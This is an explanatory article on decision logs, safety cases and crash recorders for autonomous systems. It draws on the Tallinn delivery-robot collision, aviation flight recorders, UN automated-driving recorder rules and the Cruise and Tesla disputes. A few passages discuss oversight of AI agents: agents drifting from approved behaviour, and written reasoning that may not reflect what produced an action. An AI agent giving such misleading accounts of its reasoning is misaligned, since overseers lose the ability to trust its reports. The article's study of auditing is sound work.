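# Flight recorders, signed decision logs and safety cases for autonomous systems

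## What decision logs and safety cases are

Decision logs and safety cases help hold autonomous systems, and the organisations behind them, to account. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, some weapons and software agents that act on a user's behalf. A decision log is a time-ordered record of what such a system decided or did, with the inputs, rules and versions involved. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Investigators use the log after something has gone wrong, while regulators and buyers want the safety case earlier, when they decide whether the system may operate.

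### A collision in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the bus and the robot collided. Up to nine people were injured, according to the municipal company Tallinn Transport, as reported in Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot ran under the name of the delivery company Bolt, but Starship Technologies had developed it and was its operator, the organisation that runs a system and usually holds its records.

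Tallinn Transport and Starship disagree about what the robot did after the collision. Loštšin (2026) reported for Estonia's public broadcaster, in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, that the robot left before the police arrived and that the transport company said leaving the scene of an accident may be an offence. Starship responded with its telemetry, the data that a robot sends back to its operator. According to *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, the telemetry showed that the robot stayed at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the robot waited and then drove on. Kaper (2026) reported in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that a camera on the bus filmed the impact, so there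 is at least one record that Starship does not control.

An investigator here wants to know what the robot did, second by second, and whether its own software or a person moved it off the road. A regulator needs to know why the robot was on the street at all. Part of the answer is a law Estonia's parliament passed in 2017 that lets delivery robots use pavements, as NDTV reported. The country is much stricter about cars. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that fully autonomous vehicles remain illegal there, and that even a taxi with a remote driver must carry a safety driver. But the 2017 law covers delivery robots as a class, so it isn't evidence that a particular model can tell a red signal from a green one after dark. For that, the regulator needs an argument from the maker, supported by test results.

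### Guardrails, logs and event recorders

A guardrail is a rule or check that can allow, block or escalate an action before the system carries it out. A delivery robot might have one that stops it from entering a crossing unless its software reads the signal as green, and that calls a remote employee when the software is unsure. Guardrails matter for record-keeping because each run produces a definite decision to log. A useful log entry for the Tallinn crossing would include the time, the robot's position, the signal colour the software detected and its confidence, the rule that applied, the software version and the resulting action.

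An event recorder is narrower and keeps only a short stretch of data around a trigger, usually a crash. The event data recorder (EDR) in a car, for example, stores a few seconds of data such as speed and braking. This takes little storage and protects privacy fairly well because the device discards everything else, but what it keeps depends on the choice of trigger. In Tallinn, the passengers fell because the bus braked. If the driver had stopped a metre short of the robot, the same people might still have fallen, and a recorder in the robot triggered only by an impact would have saved nothing. A decision log doesn't depend on a crash, but it takes more storage and collects more data about passers-by.

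### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is safe, for which use and in which setting. The evidence consists of test results, analyses, simulations and records from earlier use. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram, for instance in goal structuring notation.

The maker of a delivery robot might claim that its robot crosses junctions with traffic signals safely in the centre of Tallinn, by day and by night. It could argue that the robot recognises signals reliably, that it stops when it is unsure, and that a remote employee then takes over. Each step needs its own evidence: recognition rates from test drives, trials in which engineers deliberately blinded the camera, and response times of the remote staff. Writing the argument out this way lets a critic attack a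 particular step. If all the test drives took place in daylight, for example, the claim about the night is unsupported. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt or finding that, if true, undermines a claim in the case.

Who reads the safety case depends on how a product reaches its users. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle model, after tests and a review of documents, before it can be sold. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product meets the rules, and the authority steps in afterwards if it finds a fault. Europe has long used type approval for cars, while the United States has used self-certification. Public bodies and companies can also demand a safety case through procurement, their process for choosing and buying products. A hospital or an army, for example, can refuse to buy a product without one, even where no law requires it.

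### Hashes and digital signatures

Records are useful to outsiders only if they can trust them, and cryptography can provide much of that trust. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one digit in one timestamp gives a completely different one. Someone who noted a log's hash on Monday can compute it again on Friday, and if the two differ, the log has changed. This makes the log tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect a later change but the hash does not prevent it. The protection fails if the operator holds both the log and the only copy of the hash, because the operator can then edit the log and compute a new hash to match. Anchoring solves this by lodging the latest hash with someone outside the operator's control. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend hashing to logs that grow continually.

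A digital signature shows where data came from. The signer creates it with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. As long as the secret key stays secret, a valid signature means that the key's holder signed exactly these data. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a program that uses websites for people, signs its requests so that a site can tell the real agent from an impostor. But a signature doesn't show that the data are true. An operator that signs its own log can sign a false entry, or rewrite the log and sign the new version.

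### Five questions about any record

Anyone who has to rely on the record of an autonomous system can ask five things about it:

1. Has anyone altered it?
2. Is anything missing?
3. Are its entries true?
4. Does it show why the system acted?
5. Can outsiders get at it?

Hashes, signatures and anchoring help detect changes to a log, but they help much less with gaps. A log is complete if it has an entry for every decision the system issued. The system has coverage if every action passes through the component that checks and records it. Suppose a remote employee steered the robot off the road in Tallinn through a control channel that bypassed the logging software. The log could contain every decision made by the robot's own software but lack the one movement the two companies disagree about.

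Establishing that a log is true is harder still. Starship says the accident happened because the robot misread the signal. If so, a log of the robot's perceptions would show a signal that allowed it to cross, and that entry would be wrong despite being authentic and unaltered. Cryptography would not reveal the error. Finding it would require comparing the log with another source, such as the film from the bus or the city's data on the timing of the lights.

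Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that the company's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for confusing the sensors. The summary in The Machine Record is more specific and lists the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals line up. This explanation may well be right, but an investigator could not test it with data on position and speed, and would need the camera images, the software's interpretation of them and the rule it then applied. People disagree about whether a machine should also log its reasoning.

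Often, the other four questions can be answered only by someone with access to the data. The Tallinn telemetry belongs to the company whose conduct is in doubt, and the public has only that company's description of it. Delay makes access harder. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a suit against Starship by a parking attendant who alleges that one of its robots knocked her down in the university garage where she worked. Wilkins reports that she also alleges the robot rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Detailed movement data could confirm or refute that within minutes. But the incident happened in autumn 2023 and the suit was reported in July 2026, and a court can only order a company to hand over data it still has.

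### What the Singapore Consensus asks of AI agents

Software agents now face the same demand for records. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a current statement of that demand. It grew out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing risk. One of these, auditability, requires an agent's decisions and actions to stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both while the agent is running and afterwards.

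They point out that an agent calls tools, hands tasks to other agents and acts in the world, so an investigator has to rebuild a whole chain of events rather than inspect a single output. They therefore ask developers to log inputs, every use of a tool with its parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans that it rejected. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. The organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Logs may also contain sensitive user inputs and so attract attackers, a risk that Bengio and colleagues take from Google's guidance.

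The principle is strong on two of the five questions, alteration and gaps. It does less to establish truth, because a reader can verify that an entry is intact without learning whether it is correct. A separate principle, legibility, partly covers reasons by requiring that people be able to understand an agent's actions as well as reconstruct them. Access is covered least well, because it depends on who is "authorised" and the definition does not specify who decides that. A regulator would presumably qualify, but an injured passenger might not. The report also loosely describes an IBM framework as making logs tamper-proof by tying each action to a cryptographic chain of evidence, when such a chain can only make them tamper-evident.

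The Consensus is not binding, and Bengio and colleagues call their findings on agents exploratory. They write about general-purpose software agents, not pavement robots, but the definition of auditability would fit the robot in Tallinn unchanged.

### From claims to operating records

The maker writes the safety case before the system goes into use and cannot foresee every situation it will face. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), published after two delivery robots crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said, "There are millions of things that can go wrong and will go wrong." For example, sensors have more trouble with clean glass than with a dirty surface. The system itself may also change. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent which keeps information from one session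 to the next may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. They want continuous checks, independent of the agent and its own reports, that the properties established before approval still hold.

Operating records make such checks possible. If a safety case included the claim that a robot recognises signals reliably at night, the collision in Tallinn would be a defeater for that claim, and the maker would have to repair the argument or narrow the claim. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated, which looks like narrowing in practice.

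How much one accident proves depends on how the maker worded the safety claim. A single crossing on red disproves the claim that a robot never crosses on red, but it is little evidence against the claim that this happens less than once in a million crossings, unless someone knows how many crossings the robots have made. That number is also needed to interpret an earlier collision in Tallinn, in April 2020, when a delivery robot hit the wheel of a turning bus and injured no one. Usually only the operator knows the number, so its log must cover uneventful crossings and near misses as well as crashes, and record what colour the software took the light to be each time. Good figures from a log with gaps are weak support for a safety case, because a missing record could mean either that no incident happened or that nobody recorded it.

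## Aircraft flight recorders

People who call for a "black box" in a robot or an AI agent usually have the flight recorder in mind. Large airliners must carry this crash-proof data store, and an investigator independent of the airline reads it after an accident. Airlines have used flight recorders for more than sixty years, so the recorders' strengths and failures are well known.

### Origins

In the early 1950s, David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, helped investigate the unexplained crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. The investigators had wreckage but no account of the last minutes in the cockpit, and in 1954 Warren proposed a device to record the pilots' voices. His prototype stored four hours of speech and instrument readings on steel wire. Australian officials showed little interest at first, and pilots disliked being recorded because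 an employer might use the recordings against them.

The United States required data recorders on large, high-flying airliners from 1958. Australia was the first country to require voice recorders, after a crash at Mackay in 1960 killed 29 people, and the United States followed later that decade.

### What the recorders store and survive

The flight data recorder samples the aircraft's speed, altitude, acceleration, control positions, engine settings and switch positions many times a minute. US rules list 88 measurements for airliners built since 2002, and newer types store over a thousand. The recorder holds at least the last 25 hours of data and overwrites the oldest. The cockpit voice recorder has separate channels for the crew's microphones and one for the whole cockpit, which also picks up alarms and switch clicks. For many years its standard recording length was two hours.

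Both memories sit in an armoured unit. The European standards body EUROCAE sets the tests for the unit in its specification ED-112A, which the US regulator also uses.

| Test | What the memory must survive |
|---|---|
| Impact | 3,400 times the force of gravity, for 6.5 milliseconds |
| Penetration | A 227 kg weight with a steel pin, dropped from 3 metres |
| Crushing | About 22 kilonewtons for five minutes |
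| Intense fire | 1,100 °C for one hour |
| Slow fire | 260 °C for ten hours |
| Water | 30 days in sea water, and the pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres |

These tests check only that stored data survives. A recorder still stops when the aircraft's power fails, unless it has its own backup supply. Newer airliners have one that runs the voice recorder for about ten minutes.

### Who may read them

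The rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, in annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. Annex 6 lists which aircraft must carry which recorders. Annex 13 governs accident investigations. The state where the aircraft came down must open one, and its investigating authority must be independent. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) described the arrangement in an affidavit covered by The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft have defined rights to take part through representatives they appoint, including the right to attend when the investigators read out the recorders.

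Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it may not apportion blame or liability. Courts and police can do that separately. The Annex keeps blame out of investigations because crews who expect a prosecutor to use their words will speak less freely, in the cockpit and to investigators. For the same reason, it tells states not to release the audio of voice recordings to the public. Recordings can still be used for other purposes, such as a trial, if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

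### The box and its custody

Trust in a flight recorder depends partly on the device and partly on its custody. The armour ensures that data survive, and continuous recording means that nobody has to decide in an emergency what to keep. The list of required quantities also stops an airline from leaving out inconvenient ones. But passing crash tests does not protect a recorder from someone who opens it to change or hide its contents. That protection depends on who holds the recorder after the accident, who is present when it is read, and who can contradict a false account of it.

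Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that a recording is trustworthy almost entirely because someone other than the operator built and sealed the device and someone other than the operator controls its opening. He compares an AI agent's signed log to a logbook that the crew writes for itself. The log may be accurate and tamper-evident, but he writes that "the witness is also the suspect" because the log comes from the operator's own software.

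This is mostly right, though Sokolov overstates how tightly the recorder is sealed. Airlines maintain their own recorders, and large airlines must routinely analyse data from ordinary flights, usually from a second, easily accessible copy. The airline also normally has custody of the aircraft for the first hours after an accident that everyone survives, and independent custody begins only when the investigator takes over.

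### Alaska Airlines 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit some airlines don't need. The pilots landed safely and nobody died. The voice recorder was undamaged, but nobody pulled its circuit breaker, so it kept running on the ground. It stored only two hours of audio and had recorded over the emergency by the time maintenance staff went to fetch it.

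The evidence could be lost without anyone intending it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US investigator, could still use the data recorder, the crew's testimony and the aircraft itself, and it adopted its final report in June 2025. It found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the plug in place, and blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight there. Boeing had no record of the work in which its staff had opened the plug. This missing record harmed the investigation more than the lost audio did, because it concerned the act that caused the accident, and flight recorders don't cover factory work.

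Annex 6 already addressed the overwriting by requiring 25 hours of audio on aeroplanes above 27 tonnes that received their first airworthiness certificate from January 2022 onwards. The US Federal Aviation Administration proposed the same length in December 2023, but only for newly built aircraft. In May 2024, Congress required 25 hours on airliners built from May 2025 and, by May 2030, on older ones too. In late 2026, recorders on many American airliners may therefore still lawfully overwrite audio of an emergency after two hours.

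### Jeju Air 2216

The recorders on a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 failed in the opposite way. On 29 December 2024 the aircraft landed at Muan, South Korea, without its landing gear, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that held navigation antennas, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026), an Associated Press report. They probably lost electrical power after birds struck both engines. The aircraft dated from 2009 and had no backup power supply for its voice recorder.

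The memory survived, but it held no recording of the crash or of the preceding minutes, in which the crew turned back and prepared to land. That recording would have helped to explain why the landing gear stayed up. In 2025 the South Korean investigation board planned to announce that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine, but it cancelled the announcement after bereaved families objected. There was still no formal finding on the cause by late August 2026, and in October a renewed search of the mound at the crash site recovered another 62.1 kg of wreckage, as reported by 이 (2026) in *제주항공 참사 로컬라이저 둔덕 재수색 완료...기체 잔해 62.1㎏ 수습*.

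The families had reason to care who was investigating, because the board belonged to the transport ministry when the aircraft crashed and the ministry's own decisions about the antenna structure were in question. Police have since asked prosecutors to indict seven ministry officials for stating, in the days after the crash, that the structure met the rules. *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치* (임, 2026) reports that police believe the ministry deliberately left out the unfavourable rules, though police found no message ordering the omission. South Korea has moved the board under the Prime Minister. Its new chair, the aerospace engineer Choi Gi-young, took office in July 2026 and promised to speed up the investigation and strengthen the board's independence, according to *항공·철도사고조사위원회 위원장에 최기영 인하대 교수* (정, 2026).

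Keeping blame out of the investigation has also been difficult. By August, police were investigating 74 people and, as 임 reports, watching for the board's findings as they pursued the criminal case. The board may not apportion blame, but witnesses and airlines will know that its report matters to people who do.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. One of the aircraft's two combined recorders yielded about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio, including the entire short flight, but people have disagreed about how to interpret the recording.

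According to the AAIB's preliminary report of July 2025, the switches that control the fuel supply to the two engines went from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after lift-off, one second apart. Both engines lost thrust. Ten seconds after the first change, one switch went back to "run", and the other followed four seconds later, too late to save the aircraft. The report also paraphrased one exchange from the voice recording, without identifying the speakers. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not.

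A data recorder stores an electrical signal that normally follows the position of a switch, so this doesn't prove that a pilot moved the switches, as many readers concluded. The Federation of Indian Pilots disputes the AAIB's reading on the basis of simulator tests. According to *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* (Chitra), the federation takes the tests to show that the switches stayed in "run" during the first seconds, and engineers who favour its account suspect an electrical or systems failure. A simulator can show that such a failure would fit some of the data, but not that it happened. Supporters of this account must also explain why the two signals later returned to "run" one after the other.

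Physical evidence could help decide between these readings. *Air India Crash* (IANS, 2026) reported in July that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches, which makes an accidental movement less likely but does not rule out a false signal. The investigators were still having the complete thrust control module examined at the manufacturer's site in Seattle.

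The audio is the other obvious check, but outsiders cannot hear it. The AAIB told India's Supreme Court that there is an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving it to any external committee or the public. The ban on public release matches Annex 13, but withholding the audio from a court-appointed committee looks stricter than the Annex, which allows an authority to weigh the benefits of disclosure. The captain's father and a safety organisation have asked the court to supervise an independent investigation, arguing that nobody can trust the present one without independent access to the recording. They have a point, particularly about the preliminary report. Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026) reports that the AAIB's anniversary statement insisted the report set out facts and was never meant to assign blame. But the investigators chose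 to publish one exchange out of two hours of audio, and outsiders cannot judge that choice without hearing the rest.

The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the government gave an assurance in July that the pilots' federation could submit its views to the AAIB, which would deal with them if it found this necessary. The government also said the court would receive the draft final report in a sealed cover in early October. On 18 November, with the final report still not public, the government said the work was nearly finished and obtained another two to three weeks, according to Mohanty (2026) in *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*.

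### How far the model carries over

Even in aviation, accident investigations often fall short of what the rules require. Annex 13 expects a final report within 12 months where possible and an interim statement on every anniversary after that. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted 268 qualifying accidents from 2018 to 2023 and found completed investigations for only 140 (Ryan, 2026, *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*). The Flight Safety Foundation, using different data, found published final reports for about 58% of airline accidents between 2020 and 2024, and for just 41% of the fatal ones. Without a published report, other airlines learn very little from the recorder data.

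Still, 268 accidents in six years is about 45 a year, few enough for a specialist team to examine each one. Delivery robots and driverless cars have far more minor collisions, and one AI model can run as thousands of copies at once. Authorities would have to choose which incidents to investigate, and someone would have to notice those incidents first. An air accident leaves wreckage or injured people, but when a software agent sends a payment to the wrong account or deletes the wrong file, the only sign may be in a log that no one has a reason to open.

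Flight recorders also store mostly physical quantities that engineers know how to measure. Airspeed in knots means the same thing in every airliner, and investigators can check it against radar. A car's crash recorder has the same advantage for speed and braking. The Tallinn robot's classification of a traffic light, however, is a judgement by software. Its meaning depends on the version that was running, which developers may replace within weeks. An AI agent's written reasoning is even harder to interpret, since it may not describe what produced the action. Experts can argue for over a year about the signal from a two-position switch, so they will not quickly settle cases involving software judgements or written reasoning from the log alone.

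Most autonomous systems have no institution like the one that investigates aircraft accidents. After the Tallinn collision, no counterpart to Annex 13 gave the city, the robot's maker and an independent investigator the right to read the telemetry together. Sokolov's substitute for AI agents is attestation, a hardware-backed signed statement of which software a machine is running. It could provide part of what a sealed recorder does, but he acknowledges that it shifts trust to the hardware vendor and whoever checks the statement. Independent custody would be the easiest part of the aviation model to copy for robots and cars, because it needs a law and a competent authority more than new technology. Without it, recorders that are tougher or store more data would mainly improve the evidence that operators hold about themselves.

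## Data recorders in automated cars, and the Cruise and Tesla disputes

Most new cars contain an event data recorder (EDR), usually inside the computer that fires the airbags. It stores far less than a flight recorder, and after an ordinary crash no independent investigator collects it. A car that drives itself also needs a record of whether the person or the automation was in control. UN rules require a separate data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) to keep that record. How useful these records are after a crash depends heavily on who holds the data, as the disputes over the robotaxi company Cruise and the carmaker Tesla show.

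### What an EDR stores, and when

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets requirements for EDRs in cars and vans. It was issued by UNECE, the UN body whose vehicle rules apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries. The recorder continually overwrites a short buffer in temporary memory and, when triggered, saves the buffer and data from the crash to permanent memory. It records speed, braking, accelerator position and steering twice a second for the five seconds before the impact. It also records the car's change in speed a hundred times a second for up to a quarter of a second after the impact. The recorder has room for at least three events, and the driver cannot switch it off.

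The regulation excludes the date, time, location, driver's details, sound and images from the recording. This protects privacy, but an investigator then needs other evidence to show that a recording belongs to a particular crash. A counter of how many times the car has been switched on helps somewhat.

An EDR must record an event if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h, lengthways or sideways, within 150 milliseconds. It must also record one if an airbag or another single-use restraint fires, or if the car activates a device that protects people outside it, such as a pop-up bonnet.

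A collision with a pedestrian may do none of these things. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg and travelling at 50 km/h hits a person weighing 75 kg and carries them along. By conservation of momentum, the car slows to 50 × 1,800 / 1,875 = 48 km/h, a loss of only 2 km/h. Emergency braking on a dry road slows it by roughly another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. The total loss of about 7 km/h is still below the threshold. The regulation doesn't require carmakers to fit pop-up bonnets, so a car without one could kill a pedestrian without storing any data about the collision.

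### The DSSAD

Automated lane keeping systems drive a car on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h, while a driver stays ready to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires every car with such a system to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD is meant to show how the driver and the automation interacted, so it stores events, whereas an event data recorder (EDR) stores measurements. The regulation lists 16 kinds of event.

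| Subject | Occurrences that the DSSAD must record |
|---|---|
| Control of the car | Activation; deactivation; a demand that the driver take over; reduction or suppression of the driver's input |
| Emergencies | Start of an emergency manoeuvre; end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings the car to a stop; a detected collision; an EDR trigger |
| Failures | Severe failure of the lane keeping system; severe failure of the vehicle |
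| Lanes | Start, end or abandonment of a lane change; start or end of an intentional lane crossing |

Each entry contains the type of occurrence, the reason where the regulation lists one, the date and the time. For a demand that the driver take over, the listed reasons include a planned event such as a motorway exit, a system failure, an unbuckled belt and a driver who appears unavailable. An investigator must be able to identify the software version in use at the time. Times are recorded in whole seconds and may be wrong by up to one second. If several entries have the same time, the data must show their order.

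When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The 2023 text sets no minimum capacity, but the carmaker has to document the capacity it provides. According to a footnote, the responsible UN working party was considering a figure of 2,500 timestamps, which one country's study equated with six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. The data must survive the impacts used in UN crash tests, and anyone with legal access must be able to read them through the car's standard diagnostic port, even if the main power supply has failed.

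The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as an anti-tampering design, but does not mention hashes, digital signatures or anchoring. Whether an outsider could detect an altered entry therefore depends on the carmaker's design and on how closely the testing organisation examined it before approval.

The rule that the recorder must be working is much stricter. A driver can activate the automation only if the DSSAD is working, and if the DSSAD fails on the road, the car must immediately prompt the driver to take over. Airliners are usually allowed to fly for a few days with a broken recorder. Some software for AI agents follows the same principle as the DSSAD rule and does not act when it cannot write a log entry.

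### A handover three seconds before a crash

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h and reaches roadworks where the lane markings disappear. At 14:07:20 it asks the driver to take over. At 14:07:26 she grips the wheel and steers, which switches the automation off. At 14:07:29 the car hits the back of a lorry.

The EDR data begin at about 14:07:24. They show two seconds at a steady speed with nobody touching the pedals, then some steering and hard braking, then the impact. Someone with only these data might conclude that an inattentive driver had noticed the lorry too late. The regulation requires EDRs to store the status of cruise control and several simpler steering aids, but not that of automated lane keeping.

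The DSSAD would correct that mistake. It would record the demand to take over, with an unplanned event as the reason, then the deactivation, caused by the driver's steering, and then the collision and the EDR trigger.

| Question | EDR | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and did it brake? | Yes, for the last five seconds | No |
| Who was in control at the moment of impact? | No | The driver |
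| When did the car ask her to take over? | No | Nine seconds before the crash, give or take |
| Why did it ask? | No | Only the category "unplanned event" |
| Had the sensors detected the lorry? | No | No |
| Where was she looking? | No | No |

Because the timestamps are in whole seconds, a recorded gap of three seconds could be anything between two and four, even with a perfect clock, and the permitted clock error could widen the range. The car covers about 30 metres a second, so a difference of a second or two could determine whether she had any chance of stopping. The regulation lets investigators download the DSSAD entries from the last 30 seconds together with the EDR data. Where national law requires it, the download leaves out the date and time and gives only the intervals between events.

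Lawyers will care most about who was in control. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, explains that a DSSAD can confirm that an automated driving system (ADS) was driving. In that case the manufacturer, or in Great Britain the company authorised to answer for the system, would be liable instead of the person on board. Here the record shows that the driver was in control, but only for the last three seconds. She could reply that the car should have noticed the roadworks earlier, or braked for the lorry before she took the wheel. Neither device stores the data needed to judge those arguments.

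### What the 2026 UN rules add

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a regulation for countries that use type approval and a companion text that also suits countries with self-certification. Neither text alone is enough to put a driverless car on the road, and the regulation has not yet entered into force.

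The recorder annex keeps the DSSAD's list of events and adds images and time-series data, which are detailed measurements taken around a trigger. In April 2026 the group responsible for recorders agreed to make images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a public index of vehicle regulations. A May amendment, in another entry titled GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put the same window into the companion text, and the responsible working party adopted a revised version of the amendment that month. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), which summarizes last-minute changes to the regulation, mentions changes to the data recording specifications but gives no figures. Seven seconds is the figure in the agreed drafts and very probably in the adopted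 regulation.

With images, an investigator could see whether the lorry was in view before the handover. The drafters also wanted to record how the software interpreted the scene. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026), they approved definitions for detected objects at a meeting in February 2026 but did not decide whether the storage should resist fire. Airliner recorders are built to resist fire, and the protection matters in electric cars too because a battery fire can destroy the car.

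More data also makes the choice of trigger harder. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, objected to using sudden deceleration as a trigger in heavy vehicles because it was too sensitive for storing time-series data over several months. A city bus brakes hard so often that false alarms could displace data from a real crash. The associations preferred a trigger based on the restraint system, or a new independent one, alongside a "detected collision". A detected-collision trigger could also cover collisions with pedestrians that are too light to set off an EDR, but only if the car's software detects the impact.

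GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for the data to be accessible through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. In vehicles with manual controls, the driver should also be able to see on the display when the automation was switched on and off, although data protection law may restrict the exact times. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft companion text also requires manufacturers to supply the information needed to interpret the data. An investigator would then not need the manufacturer's proprietary software to open the file, but would still rely on the manufacturer to explain some of its contents. The guidance also allows the data to be "stored on or off the vehicle", and if it is stored off the vehicle, it may well end up on the manufacturer's own servers.

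### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

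The car's data were very good. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was because the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. A camera on the left side filmed the woman's legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them as part of a person. A DSSAD would have recorded a detected collision and then a minimum risk manoeuvre. Both entries would have been genuine, but neither would have shown that someone was under the car, as the video did.

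By the next morning Cruise had that video, and its staff met officials from the city, the state and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video at the first meeting.

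Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report, published in January 2024, partly reconciled the two accounts. Cruise staff had tried to play the full video at the meetings and meant to show it without explanation, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or in full. Nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman, even though more than 100 employees knew by then. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had set out to deceive them. It also criticised the company for giving journalists footage that ended before the dragging, and for failing to correct its public account.

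Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. The explanation about the internet connection is plausible for a video call, but it can't account for Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA, which also left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and avoided trial under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reporting and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

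These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a driver assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car, travelling at about 100 km/h, ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control but leaves its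 steering on.

Within minutes of the crash, the car packed video and sensor data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued, Tesla told them that it did not have the data. But the plaintiffs had a chip from the car and hired a hacker to decode it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the hacker found traces of the file and of its transmission to Tesla. Tesla then found the file on its servers.

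The plaintiffs accused Tesla of concealing crucial evidence. A Tesla lawyer told the newspaper that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not hidden them, and had believed it didn't have them. A large company can lose track of one file, but this mistake happened to favour Tesla, and the plaintiffs could expose it only because they had the chip and someone able to read it.

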